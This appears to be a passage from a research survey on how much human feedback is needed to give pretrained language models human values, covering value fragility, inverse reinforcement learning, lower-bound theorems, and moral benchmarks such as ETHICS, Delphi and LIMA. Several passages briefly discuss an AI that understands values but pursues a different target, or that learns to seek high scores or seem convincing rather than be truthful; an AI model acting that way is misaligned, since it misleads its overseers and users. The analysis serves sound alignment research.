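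Yudkowsky's *Value is Fragile* (2009) adds that omitting a single value can ruin the result. Minds that shared every human value except our dislike of boredom might fill the future with one excellent experience, repeated forever. He claims that more than one value is this essential, but not that all of them are.

The harm from leaving out a value depends on how values combine. Suppose an AI has ten units of effort to divide between pleasure and novelty, and its feedback reflected only pleasure. If the two values add, an even split is worth 5 + 5 = 10 and putting everything into pleasure is worth 10 + 0 = 10, so the omission does no harm. If they multiply, the even split is worth 5 × 5 = 25 and putting everything into pleasure is worth 10 × 0 = 0. Boredom seems closer to the multiplying case, which is why the example is persuasive.

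The harm from an omission also depends on how hard the AI optimises. If it moves only from the even split to 6 and 4, it still gets 24 out of 25. Preference fine-tuning, with its KL penalty, makes such small moves. So an assistant might behave well after a little training even though its feedback left out something vital, and the omission would show only when a more powerful system optimised harder.

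One reply is that pretraining data contains many complaints about boredom, so the model has already learned this value even though the feedback leaves it out. If feedback selects a concept the model already has, it selects the whole concept. Complexity is therefore a much bigger problem for the few-dimensions view than for the selection view.

### Understanding values and adopting them

Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher, made a version of this reply in his October 2023 LessWrong post, *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*. He argued that GPT-4 could tell good outcomes from bad ones about as well as most people can, and that anyone could query it. MIRI's writers had treated producing an explicit function that picks out what humans value as a hard problem. Barnett argued that GPT-4 came close to being such a function, so the problem had turned out easier than they expected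 and they should say so. He was careful not to accuse them of claiming that a smart AI wouldn't understand human values.

In the comments, Yudkowsky made the same distinction between knowing and caring that Soares made in reply to Belrose and Pope, and wrote that MIRI had always been talking about an AI's preferences, not its predictive model. In the burning building example, GPT-4 would object to the explosion if someone described it, but the machine causes the explosion because its target is distance, and GPT-4's knowledge of morality doesn't change that target.

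Barnett was defending something between the two things Yudkowsky distinguished, namely a model that developers can ask for judgments on demand. Such a model is more useful than knowledge that is somewhere in a network but hard to extract, because developers can use its judgments as a training signal. They no longer have to write "and she must be unhurt" by hand, which is real progress on the problem as the wish story presents it.

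But it is still difficult to keep the judge accurate on the strange outcomes that a strong optimiser finds, and to make the AI in training care about what the judge is evaluating. An assistant that wants to help and one that wants high scores would give the same answers wherever the judge is accurate. It is also hard to infer much about pretraining alone from Barnett's evidence, since GPT-4 had already been through feedback training.

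### Why behaviour cannot separate values from mistakes

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove that even unlimited data on what people do wouldn't reveal what they value, unless developers also assumed something about how people choose.

In inverse reinforcement learning, a program watches someone act and infers the reward they are pursuing. The person's behaviour depends on their reward function R and their planner p, which is the process that turns a reward into actions, including all of its biases. Both are unknown, and the program observes only the resulting behaviour, p(R).

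Take a labeller who always picks the warm reply over the blunt one. At least three explanations fit:

| Reward for warm | Reward for blunt | How the labeller chooses | Pick |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Takes the higher reward | Warm |
| −1 | 0 | Takes the lower reward | Warm |
| 0 | 0 | Takes the warm reply whatever the rewards are | Warm |

Any behavior that can be explained by a planner p with a reward R can also be explained by an opposite planner, −p, with the reward −R. The planner −p treats each reward as p would treat its opposite, so the two reversals cancel and (−p)(−R) = p(R). For example, a fully rational agent with reward R and a fully anti-rational agent with reward −R behave identically in every situation, so observing more situations cannot distinguish them. An AI that inferred the wrong reward would work to give people the opposite of what they want.

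The same ambiguity appears in reward models. The Bradley-Terry formula can include a factor c for how reliably labellers pick what they value, so that P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−c(rA − rB))). If the warmer response wins 73% of the time, the data fit c = 1 with its reward higher by 1 and c = −1 with its reward lower by 1 equally well. Developers never encounter this problem because the standard formula sets c to 1 before any data are collected.

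Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the AI already knows exactly what the person would do in every state, so more observation can't help. They also borrow a result on corrupted rewards, which shows that whatever the AI does, some reward function that fits the observed behaviour makes its shortfall at least half the largest possible.

Preferring simpler explanations doesn't help a learner escape this kind of result, though it normally would. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest program that describes it. Reversing both planner and reward takes only a few extra symbols, so the anti-rational explanation is about as simple as the true one. The explanation in which the labeller picks warmth regardless is likely to be simpler than the true one, because it contains the behaviour and almost nothing else.

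Suppose, for illustration, that a labeller's behaviour takes 1,000 bits to describe. The "regardless" explanation takes slightly more than that. An explanation that people would find reasonable must also specify how mistaken each choice was. In one well-known experiment, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. If details like these add 300 bits, a learner that halves an explanation's probability for every extra bit starts out favouring the "regardless" explanation by a factor of about 2³⁰⁰. The paper only conjectures that reasonable explanations take more bits, and supports this with evidence that people disagree about what is rational and even change their own minds about it.

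### Which assumptions would be enough

People constantly infer what others want, and their inferences often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they didn't learn from observation alone, and hope that a few such assumptions, plus enough data, would let a machine infer the rest.

The most important assumption is that people choose what they value more often than what they don't. It takes one bit to specify and rules out the explanation that people systematically act against their values, and every reward model is already built on it. It would also help to assume that when people reflect on something they did and call it a mistake, they are usually right.

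*Data for IRL*, a summary of research on what inverse reinforcement learning needs from its data, suggests two more. One is a psychological model of decisions, such as one that separates quick reactions from slow deliberation, so that a program wouldn't conclude that an addict cares nothing for their health. The other is that people's values overlap. Nearly everyone objects to hurting others needlessly, so a program learning one person's values can start from what it learned about other people.

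Comparisons avoid some of the difficulty. If someone takes the long way home, a program may infer that they like the scenery when they don't know about the shortcut. A labeller who is shown both replies can't overlook an option in that way, but can still misjudge what they read. Someone who picks the longer reply may value thoroughness or may have skimmed both and gone by length, and the assumptions above don't determine how often each happens.

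A pretrained model's training text is full of people explaining one another's behaviour, with remarks like "she meant to call but lost her nerve". To predict such text, the model has to learn how people ordinarily separate wishes from weaknesses. The theorem still strictly holds, because speech is behaviour too and nothing in the text proves that the explanations are true, so somebody has to decide to take them at face value. But that decision is easy to make, and it changes the problem from inferring values from behaviour alone to picking out an account of values that people have already written down. The theorem is a severe problem for a learner that assumes nothing, but a much weaker objection to the selection view.

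### What AlphaZero learned from one line

Values that can be instilled with a short reward function or a small dataset aren't necessarily simple, although some optimists argue that they must be. AlphaZero, the program that DeepMind trained to play chess against itself, is a counterexample. Its reward is just +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. After training, its judgements of which positions are good or bad probably contain millions of bits of information about pawn structure, exposed kings and much else that isn't in the reward.

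The example also shows that a small part of the signal can greatly change a program's preferences. If the programmers swapped the +1 and the −1, a change of one bit, the same training would produce a program that tries to get itself checkmated.

There are two good replies. First, AlphaZero's complicated judgements are about means, since a strong pawn structure matters only because it helps to win, and its goal is still one line long. People seem to be different because they come to value things such as friendship for their own sake, but the analogy alone doesn't show this. Second, one line was enough to give AlphaZero exactly the preferences its designers wanted, because the line was exactly right and the program learned its consequences by playing tens of millions of games. If pretraining gives a language model comparable experience of human life, a small feedback signal might also be enough.

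The remaining requirement is that the signal be correct. The rules of chess score every game correctly, including games no one has seen, whereas labellers score only a sample of short texts and make errors. So AlphaZero undermines the inference that values learned from little feedback must be simple, but it gives no reason to think that little feedback must fail.

### Plenty of bits about the wrong thing

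Wentworth has remarked that getting bits that are about human values is harder than getting enough bits. The amount of information in a message sets an upper limit on what the receiver can learn from it, but the receiver may learn less. For example, if you phone someone whose language you don't speak, you won't understand their directions to the station, however clear the line is.

The number of comparisons in a dataset doesn't show how much they help to distinguish between the values a model could learn. Suppose that after pretraining a model could become either truthful or merely convincing, and that labellers prefer true answers only when they can tell the difference. When they can't, both possibilities predict the same choices. A million such comparisons would therefore carry about 160,000 bits about what labellers choose, but none that help to determine whether the model becomes truthful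 or merely convincing.

Now suppose that one comparison in a thousand reaches an expert who can catch a convincing mistake. If truthfulness predicts the expert's pick with 73% probability and convincingness with 27%, each of these comparisons provides about 0.66 bits of evidence for distinguishing the two candidates. Reaching odds of a thousand to one takes about 10 bits, or about 15 such comparisons. A developer who samples at random will need roughly 15,000 comparisons to collect that many, while one who can identify the useful comparisons in advance will need only 15.

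This is encouraging for both optimistic views, because a very small amount of the right feedback can be enough. But both views depend on the developer already suspecting that the system may have learned to be convincing rather than truthful, finding cases where the convincing and truthful answers differ, and having someone who knows the right answer. For systems that know more than their labellers, this last requirement will be the hardest to meet.

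### Nayebi's lower bounds

Some researchers have tried to prove that alignment needs a great deal of information regardless of the method. *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2025) asks how long capable AI agents and people would take to coordinate, and when that is computationally feasible. *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2026) proves several lower bounds.

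The model is a conversation. There are N agents, some human and some artificial, and M objectives, each of which assigns a number between 0 and 1 to every state of the world. The agents start with different beliefs, exchange messages and update. They finish when, with probability above 1 − δ, every pair of agents expects nearly the same value for every objective, to within ε. The general bound is that for some objectives and some starting beliefs, any such conversation needs a number of bits that grows at least in proportion to

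M · N² · log(1/ε).

The formula leaves out a constant. If we set it to 1 for illustration and use base-2 logarithms, the formula gives about 27,000 bits for one person, one AI, a tolerance of 0.01 and 1,000 objectives. At 0.16 bit per comparison, that is about 166,000 comparisons, fewer than Meta collected for *Llama 2*. With ten objectives, it is about 1,700 comparisons. Nayebi calls encoding all human values intractable, but this formula supports that only if the number of values is astronomical, such as a separate one for every possible state of the world.

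A stricter bound also depends on the number of possible states of the world, D. It applies to conversations in which each bit shifts beliefs by a limited factor and the agents first work out a common starting point by a particular method. The number of bits then grows in proportion to M · N² · (Dν + log(1/ε)), where ν measures how far apart the agents' initial beliefs are. Twenty yes-or-no features make about a million states. With that many states, one objective, two agents and the same tolerance, the bound is about 2.6 million comparisons if ν = 0.1 and about 26,000 if ν = 0.001.

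Nayebi also gives a bound for agents that learn by sampling. If their beliefs differ only about something very rare, they may need an enormous number of samples to encounter it. The paper also gives a number of steps far larger than the number of atoms in the universe, but this comes from an upper bound on how long one procedure takes and doesn't show that any method needs that many.

### Do the assumptions hold for pretrained models?

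Nayebi's lower bound assumes agents that are perfectly rational, have unlimited computing power and communicate without noise. These assumptions don't weaken the bound, since real agents should find the task harder, and its other assumptions matter more.

The bounds are worst-case results. They show that agreement is this hard to reach for some objectives and starting beliefs, but they don't show that human values are among those cases. The difficulty also grows in proportion to M only if the agents learn little about one objective from settling another. If kindness to strangers, to colleagues and to animals has a common source, agreeing on one makes it easier to agree on the others, and the effective M is smaller. The few-dimensions view holds that values are related in this way, so using the theorem against that view would assume from the start that it is false.

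Pretraining lowers ν, because a model trained on human writing already has information about human judgement. In the example above, a hundredfold reduction in ν cut the number of comparisons needed by 99%. A defender of the bound can rightly reply that someone had to supply those bits too. But the bound applies to the total, most of which can come from text, and the dispute is about how much has to come from feedback.

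Under Nayebi's definition, two agents agree when they expect the same values for the objectives, whatever they then do. An AI could agree with us in this sense and still ignore those estimates when it acts, which is the situation Yudkowsky worries about. The theorem limits how efficiently an AI can come to share our estimates, a problem that pretraining seems to ease, but it does not address the harder problem of getting the AI to act on them.

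### The trilemma

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue more broadly that no procedure for training on human feedback can at once represent a diverse population, withstand attacks and changed circumstances, and be practical to compute. They argue that for a global population and tight tolerances, the computation required grows at least in proportion to 2ᵈ, where d is the number of dimensions of context. With 50 dimensions, 2ᵈ is about 10¹⁵.

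Much of this doesn't hold up. The main text states the trilemma informally and never derives the exponential. The full expression has n in the denominator. Elsewhere in the paper n is the population size, and if it means the same here, alignment would get easier as the population grows. Sahoo and colleagues also say current practice uses 1,000 to 10,000 comparisons, but Meta alone collected 1.4 million.

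Their definition of representativeness is also a problem. It requires only that the system estimate, to within ε, how much the population values its behaviour on average. Averages are easy to estimate. If people rate a system from 0 to 1, a standard inequality shows that about 38,000 randomly chosen raters are enough to estimate the average to within 0.01 with 99.9% confidence, whether the population is a million or eight billion. Picking the best of a billion candidate systems raises the number to about 142,000. An average can also be high while a minority is miserable, so the definition misses what Sahoo and colleagues most want to protect.

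The number of comparisons needed grows exponentially only if every combination of contexts has its own unrelated answer. A learner with no expectations would then have to check the combinations one by one. But if 50 features of context each shift the verdict by a fixed weight, the learner needs only those 50 weights, and by the earlier arithmetic about 2,100 comparisons could provide enough information to learn them. Pretrained models generalise across contexts, as InstructGPT did across languages. Sahoo and colleagues concede that worst-case reasoning may overstate the difficulty and that they offer no empirical test.

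Both papers end by advising against trying to cover everything. Sahoo and colleagues suggest a core of perhaps 30 values drawn from human rights. Nayebi favours small sets of values that people can agree on, and proposes concentrating oversight on the situations where mistakes would be most dangerous. This advice is sensible even if it doesn't follow from the theorems.

### Where the views make different predictions

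The selection view would be in serious trouble if capable pretrained models turned out to know little about what people value, but no side expects that. The disagreements that experiments could settle are these:

- How quickly feedback works, and on what. The selection view predicts that a few hundred examples change behaviour almost everywhere. If feedback underdetermines values, performance on familiar prompts may rise just as quickly while behaviour in out-of-distribution situations remains unsettled.
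- How many patterns lie behind people's judgements. The few-dimensions view needs a handful of them to explain most of the variation. Yudkowsky's argument implies a long tail of values that rarely affect a verdict but are occasionally decisive.
- Whether narrow training has broad effects. If feedback selects among characters that pretraining has already built, harmful examples on one topic should be able to bring out a character that is harmful on many. A learner that fits only what it was shown should change on that topic alone.
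- Whether reasons can replace examples. A stated reason can rule out a rival value that fits every example. So the underdetermination view predicts large gains from reasons where such rivals exist, and small gains from more examples of the same kind.
- How much the training procedure matters. When feedback leaves several values open, the method's own leanings have to choose between them, and two methods given identical data should produce models that act differently in new situations. If the data have already located the intended value, the choice of method should matter much less.
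- What happens as the same raters supply more and more feedback. Wentworth's version of the selection view predicts that a model learns the value early and the raters' habits later. Critics expect the habits to be there from the start, wherever they predict the verdicts as well as the value does.

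## What pretrained models know about moral and common-sense judgement

If the selection view is right, a model knows a great deal about right and wrong before anyone rates its answers, and a handful of examples should bring that knowledge out. Both claims are also compatible with the underdetermination view, so tests of moral knowledge can provide evidence against the selection view but can't settle the dispute.

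Only base models, which have had no training beyond pretraining, give a clean test of what pretraining teaches. The main studies of base models date from 2020 and 2021 and used models that are small by today's standards. Those models' failures are weak evidence about what a large base model knows now, but their successes are stronger evidence, since a bigger model trained on more text is unlikely to know less.

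### Same lessons, more pretraining

*Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced ETHICS, a set of more than 130,000 examples about justice, duties, virtues, well-being and common-sense morality. Each common-sense example describes something the narrator did, and the model must say whether the narrator clearly shouldn't have done it. Many come in pairs that differ by a few words, such as firing a gun at a paper target and firing it at a person. Paid online workers wrote the short scenarios. The long ones come from a Reddit forum whose users vote on whether the poster was in the wrong. Hendrycks and colleagues kept only posts with at least 100 votes and 95% agreement. They also avoided divisive subjects such as capital punishment, so ETHICS tests easy cases.

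"Aligning AI With Shared Human Values" fine-tuned several pretrained models on its 13,910 common-sense training scenarios, but gave GPT-3 only a few examples in its prompt. A second, harder test left out questions that a model could answer from superficial cues.

| Model | Labelled scenarios | Ordinary test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | None | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| GPT-3 | A few | 73.3% | 66.0% |
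| BERT-large | 13,910 | 88.5% | 51.1% |
| RoBERTa-large | 13,910 | 90.4% | 63.4% |
| ALBERT-xxlarge | 13,910 | 85.1% | 59.0% |

BERT-large and RoBERTa-large have the same architecture and were trained on the same labelled moral examples, but RoBERTa's pretraining used about ten times as much text. Averaged over all five parts of ETHICS, RoBERTa scored 68.0% to BERT's 56.1% on the ordinary test, and 44.1% to 27.7% on the hard one. Since the labels were the same, the difference must come from pretraining. The amount of text is not the only factor, because a simple baseline that averages word representations learned from 840 billion tokens did far worse than BERT, which learned from about 3 billion.

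GPT-3 scored lower than every fine-tuned model on the ordinary common-sense questions but higher than all of them on the hard ones. Some of what the fine-tuned models learned from the 13,910 labels was probably how to spot cues in the wording. The comparison may favor GPT-3, because the hard questions were filtered to remove those that some trained model found easy, and that model may have been more like BERT than like GPT-3. Across all five parts, RoBERTa and ALBERT scored higher than GPT-3 on both the ordinary and hard tests.

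GPT-3 scored poorly on other tasks, including 15.2% on justice, where the scoring is strict. Justice questions come in groups of four, and a model gets credit only if it answers all four correctly, so guessing scores about 6%. If errors within a group are independent, GPT-3 answered about 62% of individual questions correctly, slightly better than the 50% expected by chance, and ALBERT, which scored 59.9%, answered about 88% correctly.

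The fine-tuned models also made some absurd judgements. Hendrycks and colleagues trained RoBERTa to rate how pleasant a situation is, and it rated winning $100,000 above winning $101,000, and the death of everyone on Earth above being in a severe car accident. They also tried using the models' confidence to separate disputed cases from clear ones, but this worked poorly. The best model scored 69% on a measure where chance is 50%.

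### Finding a moral direction with a list of verbs

Fine-tuning a model on thousands of labels makes it hard to tell what it already knew. Schramowski, Turan and colleagues (2021), in *Large Pre-trained Language Models Contain Human-like Biases*, avoided this problem by giving the model no moral labels. They used BERT with an add-on, SBERT, that turns sentences into lists of numbers (embeddings), so that sentences with similar meanings get similar lists. They embedded questions such as "Should I lie?" for a set of good, neutral and bad verbs, and calculated the direction along which the embeddings varied most. This direction ran roughly from bad to good. The position of any new phrase along it, scaled to run from −1 to 1, gives the phrase's moral score.

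The model's scores were checked against the answers of 29 students and 234 people online to 117 yes-or-no questions. The scores correlated with the share of people answering yes at 0.78 for the students and 0.79 for the online group, so the scores account for about 60% of the variation in those shares. The method also picked the better of two statements in 84% of 966 pairs from ETHICS, without training on that dataset.

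The score depends on more than the verb, since "killing people" gets −1.0 and "killing time" gets 0.4. But "eating meat" gets −0.6, while the students averaged 0.0 and the online group 0.8, and "helping old people" gets only 0.1, though both groups rated it close to the maximum. The direction therefore roughly tracks what people approve of but gets many specific actions wrong.

The method relies on human guidance in two ways. When Schramowski and colleagues chose the verbs at random, the main direction correlated only moderately with people's answers, or not at all, so choosing verbs that differ morally is a kind of feedback. Somebody also has to say which end of the direction is good. But a short list of verbs and one bit to mark the good end is very little feedback, and it was enough to get a usable moral score from a 2018 model. This is good evidence for the selection view's claim that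 the knowledge is easy to reach.

This result is weaker evidence for the view that moral information takes up only a few dimensions, because the direction accounted for only about 26% of the variation among the verbs' embeddings, and a different sentence encoder had no clear single direction. Models appear to differ in how compactly they store moral information.

### Delphi and its 1.7 million judgements

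In contrast, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021) concluded in *Can Machines Learn Morality?* that models need explicit moral teaching. They collected 1.7 million judgements of everyday situations from existing datasets, including ETHICS, and used about 1.4 million to train Delphi, a model that judges descriptions such as "helping a friend spread fake news". Delphi started as a version of T5-11B, a pretrained model with 11 billion parameters, that had already been trained further on common-sense questions.

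Delphi was right 92.8% of the time on unfamiliar examples, and GPT-3 60.2%. GPT-3 reached 75.2% with three examples in its prompt and 82.8% with thirty. The 60.2% isn't quite comparable with the other figures, because it averages automatic scores for picking a category, while they average people's assessments of written answers. The table below uses automatic scores throughout for two tasks, saying whether an act is bad and agreeing or disagreeing with a moral statement. The last column is the simple average of the two scores.

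| Model | Judgements shown | Is the act bad? | Agree or disagree | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the commoner answer | None | 66.1% | 50.0% | 58.1% |
| GPT-3 | None | 52.3% | 68.1% | 60.2% |
| GPT-3 | 3 | 67.8% | 74.5% | 71.2% |
| GPT-3 | 30 | 68.9% | 82.2% | 75.6% |
| Delphi | About 1.4 million | 93.5% | 98.0% | 95.8% |

Three examples raised GPT-3's average score by 11 points. That is too few to teach a model morality, but enough to show it what kind of answer the test requires. The score without examples therefore reflects how badly the question was posed more than what GPT-3 knows.

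That leaves a gap of 20 points between GPT-3 and Delphi, and some of it also comes from the form of the answer. With thirty examples, GPT-3 put acts in the right category only 68.9% of the time, barely better than always giving the more common answer. But people accepted 83.9% of its written verdicts on the same kind of question. Delphi had 1.4 million examples from which to learn how these datasets use their categories, while GPT-3 had only thirty. The rest of the gap may well be knowledge that GPT-3 either lacked or couldn't show with thirty examples, and these results can't tell us which.

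People also contributed less than the 1.4 million figure suggests. The largest source contains 292,000 rules of thumb, one of which is that it's rude to run a blender at 5 a.m. Jiang and colleagues made more examples from these by rephrasing actions as questions, adding context, varying the grammar and reversing judgements to make false statements.

A version of Delphi built on a smaller T5 model did nearly as well, scoring 91.5% and 97.4% on the two tasks. So with over a million labels, a larger pretrained model added at most 2 points. By contrast, on ETHICS, where models had 14,000 to 28,000 labels for each part, ten times as much pretraining text made a large difference. The tests differ, so this comparison is only suggestive, but it fits the selection view. On that view, pretraining should matter most when labels are scarce, because plentiful labels can teach a model what pretraining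 left out.

### Competence or imitation

A model can agree closely with people and still reach its verdicts for the wrong reasons, such as reacting to words that usually go with bad behaviour. One test is to make a small change that matters morally and see whether the verdict changes. Another is to make a change that doesn't matter morally and see whether the verdict stays the same.

Delphi often does well on the first test. It labels killing a bear wrong, killing a bear to save a child okay, and killing a bear to please a child wrong. A program that reacted only to "killing" or "child" couldn't get all three right. But Delphi can fail the second test badly. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* quotes examples that Delphi's developers themselves reported. Delphi labelled torturing a cat in secret cruel, but okay "if others don't see it". It labelled genocide wrong, but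 okay if it creates jobs.

It's hard to believe that annotators taught Delphi this. More likely, Delphi learned that "if it creates jobs" usually makes an act more acceptable, and applied that pattern where no person would. Such cases are rare in a random sample of everyday situations, so a model can score over 90% and still make this mistake. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* argues that the problem is Delphi's grasp of which details matter, not crowdsourcing itself. Most people judge easy questions well, so pooling many of their judgements should give reliable answers. That seems right, but a system can still learn the wrong rule from reliable answers.

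*A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021), a reply to Delphi's developers, Jiang and colleagues, disputes their view that Delphi is descriptive, meaning that it predicts what people would say and doesn't tell anyone what is right. It argues that a machine that gives moral verdicts inevitably creates and reinforces norms, whatever its makers intend. It also points out that the developers used their own judgement to mark some of Delphi's answers as approximately correct. For the question of learning values, the descriptive reading is safer, since even a perfect Delphi would only predict what crowdworkers say when asked.

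### When similar acts get similar verdicts

A model can learn values from a little feedback only if it generalises from the few acts people rated to acts that nobody rated. How it generalises depends on which acts it treats as alike. A child scolded for stealing sweets should conclude that stealing money is wrong too, not that sweets are dangerous. *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values* (Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths, 2023) measured how much these similarity judgements matter.

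Researchers rewrote 50 scenarios from the justice part of ETHICS as actions, such as stealing a quarter from a storekeeper or refusing to pay a taxi driver. Twenty people rated how ethical each action was, from 0 to 100, and the average became its score. Another 200 people rated how similar pairs of actions were, with more than 20 ratings for each of the 1,225 possible pairs.

A simple learning program then played a game of 1,000 rounds. In each round it saw ten actions from a set of 25, chose one, and received that action's score with a little random noise added. The program couldn't process text, and it predicted an action's score from the scores of similar actions, using only a table of how similar each action was to every other. Afterwards it had to choose among the other 25 actions, with no further learning.

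Wynn and colleagues made 20 such tables, 16 from embedding models and four by asking GPT chat models how related two actions were. They measured how human-like each table was by its rank correlation with people's similarity ratings. None matched the ratings very closely, with correlations ranging from 0.06 to 0.40. GPT-4 had the highest correlation.

The program chose better among new actions when the table was more human-like. Across the tables, closeness to human similarity ratings correlated at 0.63 with the average score of the chosen actions and at −0.69 with the number of immoral choices (those scoring below 50). Accuracy mattered most for the similarities between new actions and rated ones, where the correlation with average score rose to 0.77. The researchers repeated the experiment with ratings of nine other qualities, including honesty, fairness, loyalty and popularity, and the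 pattern held for all but one.

The exception was difficulty. More human-like tables didn't help the program predict how difficult new actions were, and the correlation was slightly negative. Wynn and colleagues suggest that difficulty depends on a person's own abilities, so the average ratings reflect less of a shared view. If so, their method should work less well for any value on which people differ a lot.

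The evidence on safety during learning is mixed. With more human-like similarity tables, the program earned higher moral scores while it was learning, but it also made slightly more immoral choices (a correlation of 0.14). Wynn and colleagues found that the extra immoral choices scored just below the cutoff of 50, while seriously bad ones became much rarer. The evidence on speed comes from simulations with invented scores, in which they corrupted the similarity table. The more they corrupted it, the longer the program took to learn, and past a certain point it did worse than a standard method that ignored similarity.

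Human-like similarities might be better for learning any task. To test this, the researchers added an arbitrary task, in which an action's score was the length of its description, and a table in which actions counted as similar if their descriptions were about equally long.

| Similarity table | Score to learn | Average score while learning | Average score on new actions | Bad choices per 1,000 while learning | Bad choices per 1,000 on new actions |
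|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Morality | 80.0 | 71.3 | 38 | 18 |
| Length | Morality | 44.1 | 51.6 | 594 | 438 |
| Human | Length | 70.2 | 48.3 | 72 | 476 |
| Length | Length | 80.4 | 44.3 | 31 | 531 |

Human similarities gave clearly better results for morality. They aren't best for everything, since the length table did better while the program was learning length. On new actions, the length table unexpectedly did slightly worse at the length task, which Wynn and colleagues attribute to a few unlucky divisions of the 50 actions.

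With human similarities, ratings of 25 actions were enough for the program to choose well among 25 others, with 18 immoral choices in 1,000. This fits the selection view of how a little feedback should work. But the table of similarities took 28,000 human judgements to make, and it probably contains some of the answers, since anyone comparing a theft with an unpaid taxi fare will notice that both are wrong. The result supports the selection view only if pretraining provides a similar table without those judgements. The best model's correlation of 0.40 suggests that pretraining provides a rough one.

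In a further test, the researchers gradually blended each model's similarity table with the human one, and the program's performance improved for every model. This is better evidence than the correlations because the test changed only the similarities.

These results don't isolate the effect of pretraining, because the tables came from embedding and chat models. Another experiment in the paper has the same problem. Nine chat models played the game themselves, given the actions and the scores so far. They made almost no immoral choices, and even the worst averaged fewer than three per run. Wynn and colleagues attribute this to the models' extensive training on human preferences. They also tried 28 models without chat training, but those gave no answers, so the game couldn't test their moral judgement.

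### Why half-human is worst

Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*, give a mathematical reason why a learner needs fewer examples when it judges similarity the way its teacher does. They imagine a modern chemist demonstrating a reaction to a sixteenth-century alchemist. Both know the materials well, but the alchemist learns little because he groups them differently.

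In their model, a teacher describes a new object by answering questions such as "Is it more like A or more like B?" If the student sees the same similarities as the teacher, each answer provides one bit. If the two would disagree on a fraction ε of such questions, the answers are like bits sent down a noisy line, and each provides only

C = 1 + ε · log₂ ε + (1 − ε) · log₂(1 − ε)

useful bits. This is the formula that gave 0.16 bit for a comparison when labellers agree 73% of the time. The minimum number of answers the student needs grows as 1/C:

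| Share of questions on which they disagree | Answers needed, relative to full agreement |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1 |
| 10% | 1.9 times as many |
| 25% | 5.3 times as many |
| 40% | 34 times as many |
| 50% | No number is enough |
| 90% | 1.9 times as many |

The last row explains the paper's odd prediction that learning plotted against agreement forms a U-shaped curve, high at both ends and lowest in the middle. A student who disagrees with the teacher 90% of the time can be right 90% of the time by reversing every answer, provided they know to do it.

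Sucholutsky and Griffiths tested whether models that represent images more as people do learn better from little data. They compared 491 image-recognition models with more than 425,000 human similarity judgements, and had the models learn new categories from 1 to 80 labelled pictures per category. The models whose similarity judgements were most and least human-like learned better than those in between, even after the researchers accounted for how good each model was to begin with. They conclude that human-like representations are often sufficient for learning from little data but aren't necessary.

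The theory may not explain the low end of the curve. A model whose similarity judgements were unrelated to people's would disagree with them about half the time, which is the bottom of the U. To disagree 90% of the time, its judgements would have to be nearly the opposite of people's, and those of real image models probably aren't. The least human-like models may do well for another reason, such as having features that suit the task but that people don't use.

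The other side of the U matters more for learning values. The tables in Wynn's experiment all correlated positively with human judgements, so they belong on that side, where the theory also predicts steady improvement. Reducing disagreement there from 40% to 25% cuts the number of answers needed by a factor of more than six. If greater size or better training text brings a model's sense of which acts are alike that much closer to ours, the model could learn far more from the same few hundred ratings.

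### Verdicts and conduct

GPT-3 could tell acceptable acts from wrong ones fairly well after seeing a few examples. Yet Schramowski and colleagues calculated from published data that, in a standard test of toxic language, it produced at least one extremely toxic continuation for 12% of the prompts. These results are compatible because a model that predicts text has to be able to continue both insults and apologies, and recognising cruelty helps it do both.

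Schramowski and colleagues then used BERT's moral direction to filter text as GPT-2 wrote it. They scored each likely next word in context and removed those that made the text unacceptable. The share of prompts with an extremely toxic continuation fell from 9.8% to 1.2%. The filter improved GPT-2's output without changing what GPT-2 had learned about morality.

Wynn's learning program acted on what it learned because its programmers had built it to choose actions with high predicted ratings. Better predictions therefore automatically led to better choices. A language model has no such built-in rule, and a high score on ETHICS doesn't show that training has created one.

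## How little information turns a pretrained model into an assistant

A pretrained model can tell a kind reply from a cruel one, but it can write either. *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu et al., 2023) proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model learns nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that later training only teaches it which style and format to use with people. If the hypothesis is right, a small set of examples should be enough to settle whether the model writes kind replies or cruel ones.

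The hypothesis resembles the selection view, except that under the hypothesis feedback selects a way of answering instead of human values. Evidence for the hypothesis therefore supports the selection view only to a limited extent. The more of feedback's effect a change of format explains, the less reason there is to think that the feedback taught values.

Supporters point out that a model can become an assistant through training on few examples, changes to few of its parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), or a good prompt alone.

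### A thousand examples

Zhou and colleagues made LIMA by fine-tuning a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 1,000 prompts paired with answers. They took 750 of these examples from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and a Reddit forum for short stories, and wrote or edited the other 250. They trained LIMA without comparisons between answers or a reward model. Crowd workers then compared LIMA's answers to 300 prompts with answers rival systems gave in April 2023.

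| Rival | Share of prompts on which LIMA's answer was equal or better |
|---|---|
| DaVinci003, which OpenAI had trained on human feedback | 65% |
| Bard | 58% |
| Claude | 46% |
| GPT-4 | 43% |

These other models started from different pretrained models than LIMA did, so LIMA's lead over DaVinci003 may come as much from a better starting point as from better examples. The comparison with Alpaca avoids this problem because the researchers trained the LLaMA model that LIMA started from on Alpaca's 52,000 examples. Crowd workers still tended to prefer LIMA.

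In tests on a smaller model, training on 16 times as many Stack Exchange answers didn't improve ChatGPT's ratings of the model's helpfulness, while filtering the answers for quality raised the ratings by half a point on a six-point scale. But the filtering relied on human feedback, since Stack Exchange users had voted for every answer that passed. The researchers also used 50 further prompts to choose by hand when to stop training. Training on the 1,000 examples therefore used more human judgement than their number suggests.

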